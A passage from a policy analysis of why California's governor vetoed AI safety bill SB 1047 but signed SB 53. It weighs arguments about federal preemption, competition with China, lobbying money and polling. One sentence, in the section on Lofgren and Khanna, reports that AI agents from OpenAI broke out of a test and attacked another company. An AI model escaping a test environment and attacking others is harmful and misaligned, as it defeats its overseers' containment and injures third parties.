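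Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also issued a statement at about the same time. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quoted her calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and more harmful than helpful. She also said she wanted California to lead on AI, so her complaint was about the bill's quality, not the state's right to pass one.

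Industry groups quickly used these statements. OpenAI cited Lofgren and Pelosi in its letter, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna in its letter to Newsom. This gave the companies support from well-known Democrats in the governor's own state.

### The reply that Congress had passed nothing

Supporters of SB 1047 answered that there was no federal law to defer to. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to Pelosi and the eight members in *Setting the Record Straight*, calling it surprising that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would try to obstruct a state that was making progress. After the veto, Michigan Public (2024) quoted Wiener's complaint that developers of extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

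OpenAI's letter inadvertently supports this reply. To show that Congress was active, the company listed three bills it had endorsed. As OpenAI described them, one gave congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research computing and one addressed AI education. None of those descriptions includes a safety duty for developers. The company also pointed to President Biden's executive order and to voluntary commitments leading labs had made to the White House. Trump revoked the order five months after the letter, so part of the federal alternative OpenAI had offered was gone before SB 1047 would have required its first audit.

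On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were both "moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Others pressed her and her colleagues to follow through. Within days, Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) described new calls for federal rules. MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, announced a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation asking the members of Congress who had sought the veto to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked, including whistleblower protections. Two years later, the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

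The warning about fifty conflicting sets of rules has also held up only partly. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier developers, and Massachusetts was negotiating one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state and international rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that they mostly agreed on how to govern frontier AI, through published safety plans, risk assessments, safeguards and protection against theft, but disagreed more on what to cover. New York's deadline for reporting incidents was 72 hours, while California's and the European Union's depended on severity. These differences create extra legal work, but a company can satisfy two deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The harder case, in which one state forbids what another requires, has been mostly theoretical.

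Newsom sided with the bill's supporters on this question. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) told people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's "potential national security implications" that "I disagree." National security was the strongest part of the federal argument, and he could have adopted it without political harm, since members of his own party had just made it. He mentioned the AI Safety Institute's work as an example of evidence-based guidance rather than as a reason for the state not to regulate.

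If the letters from members of Congress persuaded Newsom of anything, it was probably that the evidence behind SB 1047 was thin. Lofgren and Eshoo had complained that the bill lacked an "evidentiary basis" and dwelt on speculative dangers rather than demonstrable ones. Newsom drew the same contrast at the Salesforce conference in September, and in his veto message he called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

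### What SB 53 conceded to Washington

SB 53 lets developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to California's reporting rule and is intended to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version, even if that version doesn't require it to report to California.

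A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates California law, so even voluntary federal guidance would become binding on a developer that chose it. Cal OES must cancel the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions, for example because a new administration has weakened it.

The route covers only incident reports, so a large developer would still have all its other duties to the state. Cal OES may also decide not to designate anything.

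SB 53 accommodates federal policy in a few other places. When the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must align them with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, or where federal law preempts it. The Constitution would require the preemption exception even without that provision.

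SB 53 prevents a patchwork of local rules within California. No city or county can enforce a rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, could not write its own version of SB 1047, for example. Many in the industry wanted Congress to preempt state laws in a similar way, although the California legislature put state duties in place of the local ones.

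Newsom made a broader promise in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025). He wrote that oversight of AI safety, especially on national security, involves "joint work with the federal government". If the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed" SB 53's protections, he wanted the legislature to align the law with them so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He did not offer to give way to weaker standards, and he asked legislators to keep the "high bar" that SB 53 had set. He also described SB 53 as a possible blueprint for places beyond California and thought it would give "by extension, the nation" more confidence in frontier models.

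OpenAI had asked for much more in a letter that its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) proposed that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements once it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified almost at once, because it had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, evaluate its models.

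| | OpenAI's request | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside rules that count | The European code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency | Federal laws, regulations or guidance that Cal OES designates |
| State duties they replace | State requirements on frontier developers | Incident reporting only |
| How strict they must be | No minimum stated | Substantially equivalent to California's rule, or stricter |
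| What the developer must do | Sign the code or agreement | Declare its choice, then meet the federal standard |

In support of his proposal, Lehane reasonably pointed out that federal testers can use sensitive information that no state has, and a state that rewarded companies for working with them might get better tests than it could run itself. But signing an agreement does not show that a company has kept its promises. And a company that accepts European rules in place of California's cannot argue very strongly that frontier AI should be left to the federal government. OpenAI's complaint in 2025 was about having to follow similar rules twice.

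### Attempts to displace state laws

The most direct threat to SB 53 came before the legislature passed it. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the federal budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, after objections from both parties and from Republican governors. If the moratorium had become law, Newsom might have signed a bill that the state could not enforce until 2035. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, Addicting Info's October 2026 review of the conflict, found that later efforts to attach similar language to other bills had also failed.

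Trump then tried to act without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked White House advisers to draft a national standard that would override conflicting state laws. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

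A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised can override one, so the order relied on lawsuits and grant conditions.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems. The Justice Department joined the case in the federal government's first attempt to have a court strike down a state AI law. The department argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May, and the parties are still disputing what remains.

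The argument against Colorado would not work against SB 53, which has no rules on discrimination. A challenger would need a different argument, perhaps that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment or burdens interstate commerce too heavily. The second claim resembles the patchwork objection, but SB 53 treats developers inside and outside California alike and mainly requires documents. SB 53 would be harder to challenge than SB 1047, under which a California court could have stopped the release of a model.

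In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force. Its job is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*), so it appears to target people who misuse the technology, not state legislatures.

Congress also returned to the subject with proposals to replace state rules instead of just removing them. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. This would very probably cover SB 53. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections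 for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft also required audits of the leading labs twice a year, but that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between members who wanted to compromise and members who wanted much more sweeping rules.

A Senate draft in September went further on both regulation and preemption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. SB 1047's opponents had fought hardest against its duty of care and its power to stop a release. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but saw no quick path to a law.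 Later that month, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive federal framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

The executive order has not stopped California from regulating frontier developers. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and by late October Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules. In November Newsom's office was proposing to strengthen SB 53. That month California's attorney general also sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported.

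### Whether the objectors wanted a federal rule

When Congress is unlikely to act, a company can call for federal regulation without much risk of getting any. Supporters of SB 1047 suspected that many of its opponents were doing this. That suspicion can be tested against what those opponents did when they had a chance to support a binding federal rule, or to get rid of state rules without a federal replacement.

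OpenAI's early conduct fits the suspicion fairly well. The federal bills it endorsed in 2024 would have built research and expertise without restraining the company. After Trump returned to office, OpenAI asked his administration for relief from state AI rules, as Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations* reported. OpenAI's August 2025 letter is more ambiguous, because the European code the company had offered to sign contains real requirements, which OpenAI called similar to many that California was considering.

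By 2026 OpenAI was asking for more. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called for federal requirements on independent audits, incident reporting, security and whistleblowers. Until Congress passed them, he wanted states to copy one another's laws to create a national standard from below, which he called "reverse federalism". He still thought that states should not manage serious national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. But he now accepted state laws as a way to reach a federal rule, whereas OpenAI's 2024 letter had left states to deal with matters like deepfakes, bias in hiring and the construction of data centres.

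Lofgren and Khanna have changed their positions less. In 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked another company, both told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna said it was better to regulate "at the federal level", and that he had been calling for an AI Safety Institute with power to regulate reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. Most of the other signers declined to comment or did not reply.

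Khanna, at least, seems to want a binding rule. A federal agency that regulated a training method would intrude further into a developer's work than most of SB 1047 would have. Lofgren has mainly supported research and guidance. She and Eshoo had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which they credited with leading to a federal framework for managing AI risks, and the science committee had held fifteen hearings in which those risks were a major focus. Their party did not control the House, so the lack of a federal law does not prove that either member was insincere. But they knew this in August 2024 when they asked Newsom to wait for Congress, which in practice meant having no binding rule for some time.

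The House moratorium is the clearest case of people preferring no rule, because it would have suspended state laws without replacing them with any safety duties. The 2026 drafts make the old objection easier to take seriously, because someone who wants strict federal rules can now point to a proposal that contains them. Democrats won the November midterm elections, so their divisions over preemption will matter more in the next Congress.

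### How well the objection fits the two outcomes

The most direct evidence counts against the federal objection as an explanation of the veto. Newsom rejected the objection in his veto message, and a year later he cited the absence of a federal framework as a reason for California to act. He could have been hiding some reasons for the veto, but he had no obvious motive to hide this one.

The text of SB 53 changed to accommodate this objection, through the reporting route and the other clauses on federal law. The concessions were real but small, and OpenAI did not get the broad exemption it wanted. OpenAI later softened its position, but Lofgren and Khanna did not.

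The strongest evidence against the objection is that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 in 2025. Both were state bills on the same subject, and Congress had passed no frontier safety law before either decision. By September 2025 the White House was also more hostile to state regulation than it had been a year earlier. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 because he thought AI safety was a federal matter, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53.

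A weaker version of the objection could still have contributed. SB 1047 would have required state officials and judges to decide whether a company's precautions against biological or nuclear weapons were reasonable, and OpenAI thought they lacked the expertise to do so. Under SB 53, they mostly have to check whether a company has published its plan and followed it. A governor who doubted the state's ability to assess weapons risks could consistently have vetoed the first bill and signed the second. But Newsom never expressed that doubt about SB 1047, and his administration's proposals of November 2026 would require the state to make more such judgments.

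## The objection that China would gain

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that if American developers had to delay models for tests and audits while Chinese developers did not, the United States could lose its lead in a technology with obvious military uses. Unlike the cost objection, which was about harm to companies and the state's economy, this one was about harm to national security.

### The argument at its strongest

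A country with the best AI models can use them to find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks, analyse intelligence and design weapons. It can also use them to build better models. A lead of a few months could therefore be valuable, and a rule that delays developers by weeks could erase much of that lead.

Suppose American developers are three months ahead and a law delays each new model by two weeks. If a company can keep working on the next model during the delay, it loses a sixth of its lead once. But if it needs each model to help build the next, the delays add up, and after six generations the lead is gone. SB 1047 could have caused delays that add up, because a developer could not have used a covered model for other research until it had assessed the risks and put safeguards in place.

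A lead of about that size is realistic. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones available to the public. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so comparisons of public models probably understate their lead.

Opponents also made this argument on safety grounds. *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from the technology trade associations SIIA and CTA, warned that the bill would direct users to "less safe foreign models". The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), which 13 other groups signed, argued that the bill would keep American businesses from building AI that could protect people against dangerous models made elsewhere. If these groups were right, the bill could have increased the risk of catastrophe even if every American developer complied.

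The claim that such laws do not bind Chinese developers is partly right, because the laws could apply to them but would be hard to enforce. Both bills define a developer by what it trains, so a Chinese company that offered a large enough model to Californians could have had the same duties as an American one. But California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States, and it could not stop Californians from downloading weights the company published in Beijing.

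### Who raised China, and how prominently

The Carnegie Endowment (September 2024) summarised the industry's argument that SB 1047 would hamper innovation and make California and the United States less competitive. Most opponents were no more specific than that, and the few who named China said little about it.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the China argument most fully. Near the start of its August letter, the firm told Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the most advanced American models, so this was the worst time to add burdens. It then listed seven main objections to the bill, none of them about China. In the section on California's economy, it again mentioned China, as one of the places that might attract developers away from the state. This was a weak use of the argument, because the serious worry was that Chinese developers would overtake American ones,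 and a San Francisco lab that disliked audits could move to Texas far more easily than to Shanghai.

OpenAI mentioned China in one sentence of its 2024 letter, giving as a reason for Congress to act instead of California that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo mentioned China in the last paragraph of their letter to the Assembly speaker, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. They wrote that the United States was ahead of China but that its lead was "by no means guaranteed". Twelve days earlier, in a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also published, Lofgren had worried about American competitiveness without mentioning China. Her foreign example was Europe, where Meta had held back a model.

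Other opponents asked for a veto without using the argument. Neither the U.S. Chamber of Commerce nor NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from eight groups, mentioned China. The joint letter warned that California would end up like Europe, with heavy regulation and a weak technology sector. An earlier appeal, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, opened with a warning about America's global leadership, but none of its four main concerns was about China. The text of the founders' and researchers' *Open Letter* did not mention China either, although one signatory, Rahul Sood of Irreverent Labs, attached a comment asking Newsom whether he would rather see China or America win.

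Lehane made the objection most explicitly a year later, while SB 53 was before the legislature. In a letter to Newsom, he wrote that companies in "the communist-led People's Republic of China" were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. The argument took up one paragraph near the end of the letter, after the request that California accept European or federal commitments in place of its own rules. OpenAI (2025) announced the letter publicly the next day and put the Space Race comparison in the announcement's opening paragraph.

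Lehane complained about inconsistent standards, so his argument does not show that every safety rule would help China. He proposed that California recognise a European code that has its own safety requirements. His company offered to sign that code, which it would probably not have done if it thought any safety rule would put China ahead.

Other opponents of SB 53 put little emphasis on China. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, they mostly complained privately to Wiener's office, citing needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies brought up the Chinese company DeepSeek to argue that small developers could be dangerous too.

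### Four replies

Supporters could answer, first, that disclosure takes almost no time. SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model, without a waiting period or state approval. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a developer can comply by including the required information in a system card, the technical document that large developers already publish with new models. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener described SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. A company that had kept those commitments would lose very little time.

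This reply is weaker for SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued in 2024 that the bill's risk assessments resembled procedures developers already claimed to follow. But the bill would also have required developers to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and no one could predict how long it would take to fix the problem.

The second reply is that chips matter more than state law. Since October 2022 the federal government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese developer that cannot get enough chips will have trouble catching up, even if its American rivals have to file more paperwork. But if chip controls preserve a lead of only a few months, a delay of several weeks caused by California's rules would still matter.

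A delay in the United States can also slow Chinese developers, because they can train their models on the outputs of American ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. If an American company releases a model a month late, a rival that depends on its outputs also has to wait. The rival would gain the full month only if it could make the same progress without those outputs.

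The third reply concerns theft. A government that steals a model's weights gets the results of a training run without paying for it or doing the research, and needs chips only to run the model. SB 1047 would have required developers to secure their models before training began, including against foreign intelligence services. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers. That could have helped too, because a Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them in an American data centre.

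The California Chamber of Commerce called the cluster rules "industry-killing" and predicted that customers would leave American cloud providers. Some might have left, but an opponent worried mainly about China still had a good reason to want at least this part of the bill. SB 53 omits the cluster rules and lets each large developer choose its own security measures. The reply about theft is therefore a better defence of SB 1047 than of SB 53.

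The last reply is that China regulates its own developers. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow national rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Chinese developers therefore face delays too, some longer than any in SB 53. But the rules are largely about political content. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre may still help someone make a weapon, so Chinese regulation is a better reply to the complaint that only American companies face rules than to the worry about weaker safeguards.

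### Little sign of China in either decision

Newsom did not mention China or any other foreign rival in his veto message. The only race he described was "to regulate a technology still in its infancy". Michigan Public reported that he was concerned for California's companies as Silicon Valley "competes in the global AI race", but that phrase was the reporter's. His silence on China counts against this explanation of the veto, because a Democratic governor could have named China with very little political risk after Lofgren, Eshoo and OpenAI had just done so.

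Newsom again left China out when he signed SB 53. In his signing message, he gave national security as a reason for the law, writing that it would help the state protect "public safety, cybersecurity, and national security". This is close to the opposite of Lehane's argument that state rules would weaken the country. Newsom's office also presented the law as a way to advance California's "world-leading" AI industry, so he was plainly thinking about competition, but he did not name a competitor.

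The amendments also give the objection little support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, and connected none of them to China. One may still have eased the concern about China, because developers no longer had to publish their risk assessments for models used internally, which keeps that information from foreign rivals. But it also keeps the information from domestic competitors, and the opponents' complaint had been about trade secrets. In 2024 the committee had explained each of its main amendments to SB 1047, also without mentioning a foreign rival.

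No amendment could have made Chinese companies obey California law. Legislators could address the objection only by making the bill less demanding, which other opponents wanted for other reasons. No major opponent offered to drop its opposition in return for a change aimed at China. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Lofgren praised him in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats on the grounds that rules should rest on empirical data and that AI was a federal matter.

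Chinese competition was also more visible when Newsom signed SB 53 than when he vetoed SB 1047, because R1 and other strong Chinese open-weight models had been released in between. If fear of China had decided the veto, it should have made him more reluctant to sign SB 53. He
 signed partly because SB 53 threatened much less delay, but stronger Chinese competition was evidently not enough to stop a law with light requirements.

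### Where the argument carried weight

The objection about China mattered more in Washington. In July 2025 the White House's AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, recommended directing federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. On 10 September, as SB 53 neared its final votes, Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that the White House saw the bill as another reason to push for a federal block on state AI regulation. In November, President Trump wrote on social media that without a single federal standard, China would easily catch up.

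The executive order he signed in December against state AI laws made the same argument. Its opening section described the United States as in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and said that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win, but that excessive state regulation was getting in the way. Rivalry was among the first reasons the administration gave for trying to displace laws like SB 53, whereas opponents in Sacramento had mostly mentioned it in passing.

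The argument that China would gain suits a president better than a governor, because the federal government is responsible for defence and foreign policy, and a president who wants to override fifty legislatures needs a national reason. But rivalry with China does not by itself make a state law unconstitutional, and the Justice Department relied on equal protection instead when it challenged Colorado's AI law.

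The administration's own conduct suggests that it did not put the lead over China above everything else. On 8 December 2025, three days before he signed the order, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved customers in China its H200 chips, which are far more powerful than those it had previously been allowed to export. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but a large supply of better chips would probably help Chinese developers more than a California transparency report would. Congress has not treated speed as decisive either. By September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, which could delay a release far longer than SB 53 does.

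### Whether SB 1047 would have passed without a rival

If no other country had been close to building frontier models in 2024, SB 1047 would probably have had a somewhat better chance of becoming law, but still well below 50%. Lofgren and Eshoo would have had to cut a paragraph from their case against the bill, OpenAI a sentence and Andreessen Horowitz a few lines, while Newsom could have sent the same veto message. Google, Meta and OpenAI would still have wanted to avoid audits and liability, investors would still have worried about startups, and California would still have feared losing companies to Texas.

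If the United States had never had China as a rival in AI, more than the letters about SB 1047 would have been different. The federal government might have been less protective of American AI companies and more willing to regulate them. That could have made Newsom more comfortable with strict rules, or it could have led to a federal law that made SB 1047 largely unnecessary. The more of the rivalry's history one removes, the harder it is to tell which bill would have reached him.

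Rivalry with China more plausibly strengthened other objections. Andreessen Horowitz used it to make the economic cost sound more urgent, and OpenAI used it to argue for federal control. Lofgren and Eshoo went straight from the need to promote innovation to the uncertain US lead over China, and they sent Newsom a copy. He may have considered China as part of a general worry about slowing the industry, though nothing he wrote confirms it. If he did, that worry would have counted heavily against SB 1047, which could delay a release, but hardly at all against SB 53, which lets a company publish its paperwork on release day.

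## The view that lobbying and political interest decided the outcome

Many of SB 1047's supporters thought that Newsom vetoed it to please powerful people and that the reasons in his veto message were a pretext. Teri Olle, whose group Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill, blamed "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Wiener called the veto a setback for anyone who wanted oversight of "massive corporations". He also complained that Newsom's office had not offered its criticisms in time to amend the bill, but he did not accuse the governor of bowing to donors. Lovely attributed the veto to an industry pressure campaign.

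### Why supporters suspected pressure

The suspicion that lobbying and political interest decided the outcome started with the complaint about small models in the veto message. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill, and thought his true reason was some mix of worry about the industry, successful lobbying and presidential ambition.

The opposition was large and well connected. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organisations registered against the bill. As the bill advanced through the legislature, opponents turned to the governor. On 28 August 2024, before the Assembly had voted, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) publicised a joint letter asking him to veto it. Bloomberg (2024) reported that Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, organised a pressure campaign in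 California from Washington. In August 2024, Lovely reported in The American Prospect that Y Combinator had also hired its first lobbyist in the state, who had close ties to Newsom.

Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Governor Gavin Newsom. In 2020 Newsom attended Kinney's birthday dinner at the French Laundry, an expensive restaurant, in breach of the state's COVID rules. The outcry helped opponents force a recall election in 2021. California caps donations to candidates for governor but not to an official fighting a recall. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's defence.

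One of them was Ron Conway, an early investor in many technology companies. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of SB 1047, put his donation at $200,000 and credited him with helping to rally the industry against the recall of Newsom. By the same account, Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047 too, which meant that Newsom was deciding on a bill opposed by someone who had helped him stay in office.

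Newsom was also a likely presidential candidate. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run in the next four to eight years. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* presented this as the whole explanation. KQED's *California Blinks* noted that his ambitions were presumably on hold because Kamala Harris was then the Democratic nominee, but a run in 2028 or later would need the same donors.

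Political interest can involve more than donors. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry that causes the biggest swings in the state's income tax revenue. Any governor, with or without presidential hopes, has to worry about that revenue. This explanation is more believable than the idea that Newsom was repaying a favour, but it is hard to tell apart from the objection about innovation.

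### Pelosi and the other Democrats in Congress

Nancy Pelosi's statement against SB 1047 was probably the most valuable help its opponents got from inside Newsom's party. Pelosi is close to Newsom, and Lovely thought it was the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill. She praised Newsom online less than an hour after the veto.

Politico reported that many people saw Pelosi's intervention as an attempt to undercut Wiener, who wanted her seat in Congress and seemed likely to face her daughter Christine for it. Pelosi later endorsed one of Wiener's opponents, but that doesn't show why she opposed his bill in 2024. The theory that Newsom vetoed the bill to deny Wiener a victory also doesn't easily explain why he signed SB 53, when the election was a year closer and Wiener could campaign on the new law.

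Another theory is that Pelosi had a financial interest in blocking the bill. Lovely found that her household owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to her 2023 disclosure. But investors did not seem to think the bill mattered much to such companies, which suggests she had little to lose from it. On 17 September, when Newsom warned of a "chilling effect", traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut the odds of his signing from 46% to 20%. Mowshowitz looked for a matching jump in technology shares and found none, either that day or on the first trading day after the veto.

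The flat share prices also make it harder to explain why the industry fought so hard. A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that the bill's conditions "really aren't that bad". Lovely argued that companies feared any binding rule would set a precedent, which might cost them more later than SB 1047 would have cost them immediately.

Zoe Lofgren, who organised the eight members' letter to Newsom, also contacted state legislators herself before a key vote. Lovely examined the 20 largest career contributors to each of three signers, Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. AI companies, AI investors and their employees had given the three more than $2.7 million, and software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million. These contributions made up nearly half of what the three had received from their top contributors.

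These are career totals, and Lofgren and Eshoo had been in Congress since the 1990s, so much of the money long predates SB 1047. The three also represent parts of Silicon Valley, where many of their constituents work for the donors. Even a member who didn't care about donations would hear a lot from Google. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, opposed the bill on similar local grounds, warning that it would undermine the city's economy (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

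### What the companies spent

Organisations that lobby California's government must report their total spending every quarter, but they do not have to say how much they spent on each bill, according to CalMatters. Nobody can therefore work out from the filings what the industry spent against SB 1047.

Google reported spending more than $10.7 million on state lobbying from July to September 2024, the quarter of the Assembly vote on SB 1047 and the veto. This was the largest quarterly total by any organisation in a decade, but nearly $10 million of it went to two associations that ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology companies help pay for journalism. That left roughly $1 million for all of Google's other state lobbying, including its work against SB 1047 and other AI bills. All lobbying in the state came to nearly $168 million that quarter.

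| Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $800,000 from Google and Facebook | January to June 2024 | State lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies |
| More than $10.7 million from Google | July to September 2024 | All its state lobbying, mostly advertisements about journalism bills |
| At least $2.5 million from large technology companies and their associations | January to June 2025 | State lobbying on all subjects |
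| More than $39 million from AI and cryptocurrency companies | 2025 | Lobbying, campaign money and other spending on California politics |

The first row comes from the Los Angeles Times and the second from CalMatters. The third is a count by The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, in *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?* The last is from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

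Much of the 2025 money went towards future elections. CalMatters (2026) attributed nearly $30 million of the $39 million to Meta, including $20 million for a political committee. A national super PAC, Leading the Future, started that August, while SB 53 was before the legislature. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* reported that Leading the Future had at least $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz, Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2026) reported that AI super PACs had almost $200 million by April 2026.

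A super PAC could threaten legislators who were on the ballot in 2026. Newsom could not run for governor again, so a super PAC could threaten him only by opposing him in a presidential campaign or opposing his allies in their races.

### The polls

Supporters of the bill cited polls in which large majorities agreed with them. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, one of the sponsors, commissioned a California poll in May 2024 that found 77% support. A national YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, an ally of another sponsor, put support at nearly 80%, according to Fortune (2024). Both questions mentioned AI that could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, and said companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards". Neither included an argument against the bill.

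The California Chamber of Commerce got a very different result when it polled more than 1,000 people between 9 and 12 August. Only 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. Before answering, respondents heard that the bill would create a new state agency, and that "small startup companies" might owe fines of tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". They also heard that companies might leave California, but nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or safety tests.

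Wiener told Lovely that the question described "a made-up bill". The Chamber replied that the question's wording came from the bill's text. The August draft did contain a new regulatory body, and a well-funded young lab could have faced a fine of that size. But the word "small" was badly misleading, given the bill's $100 million threshold.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, surveyed 1,000 California voters on 4 and 5 August and found 65% support for the bill (*Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*). Support can hardly have fallen from 65% to 28% within a week, so most of the gap must come from the wording of the questions.

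| Poll | What respondents heard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, May | Catastrophic dangers and "reasonable safeguards" | 77% support |
| AIPI, July | Cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also "needlessly create red tape" | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| California Chamber of Commerce, August | Fines for startups and orders from "state bureaucrats" | 28% support, 46% oppose |
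| AIPI, later in August | "conduct safety tests" and liability for "catastrophic harm" | 70% support |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | Wording agreed with a critic, arguments in random order | 62% support, 25% oppose |

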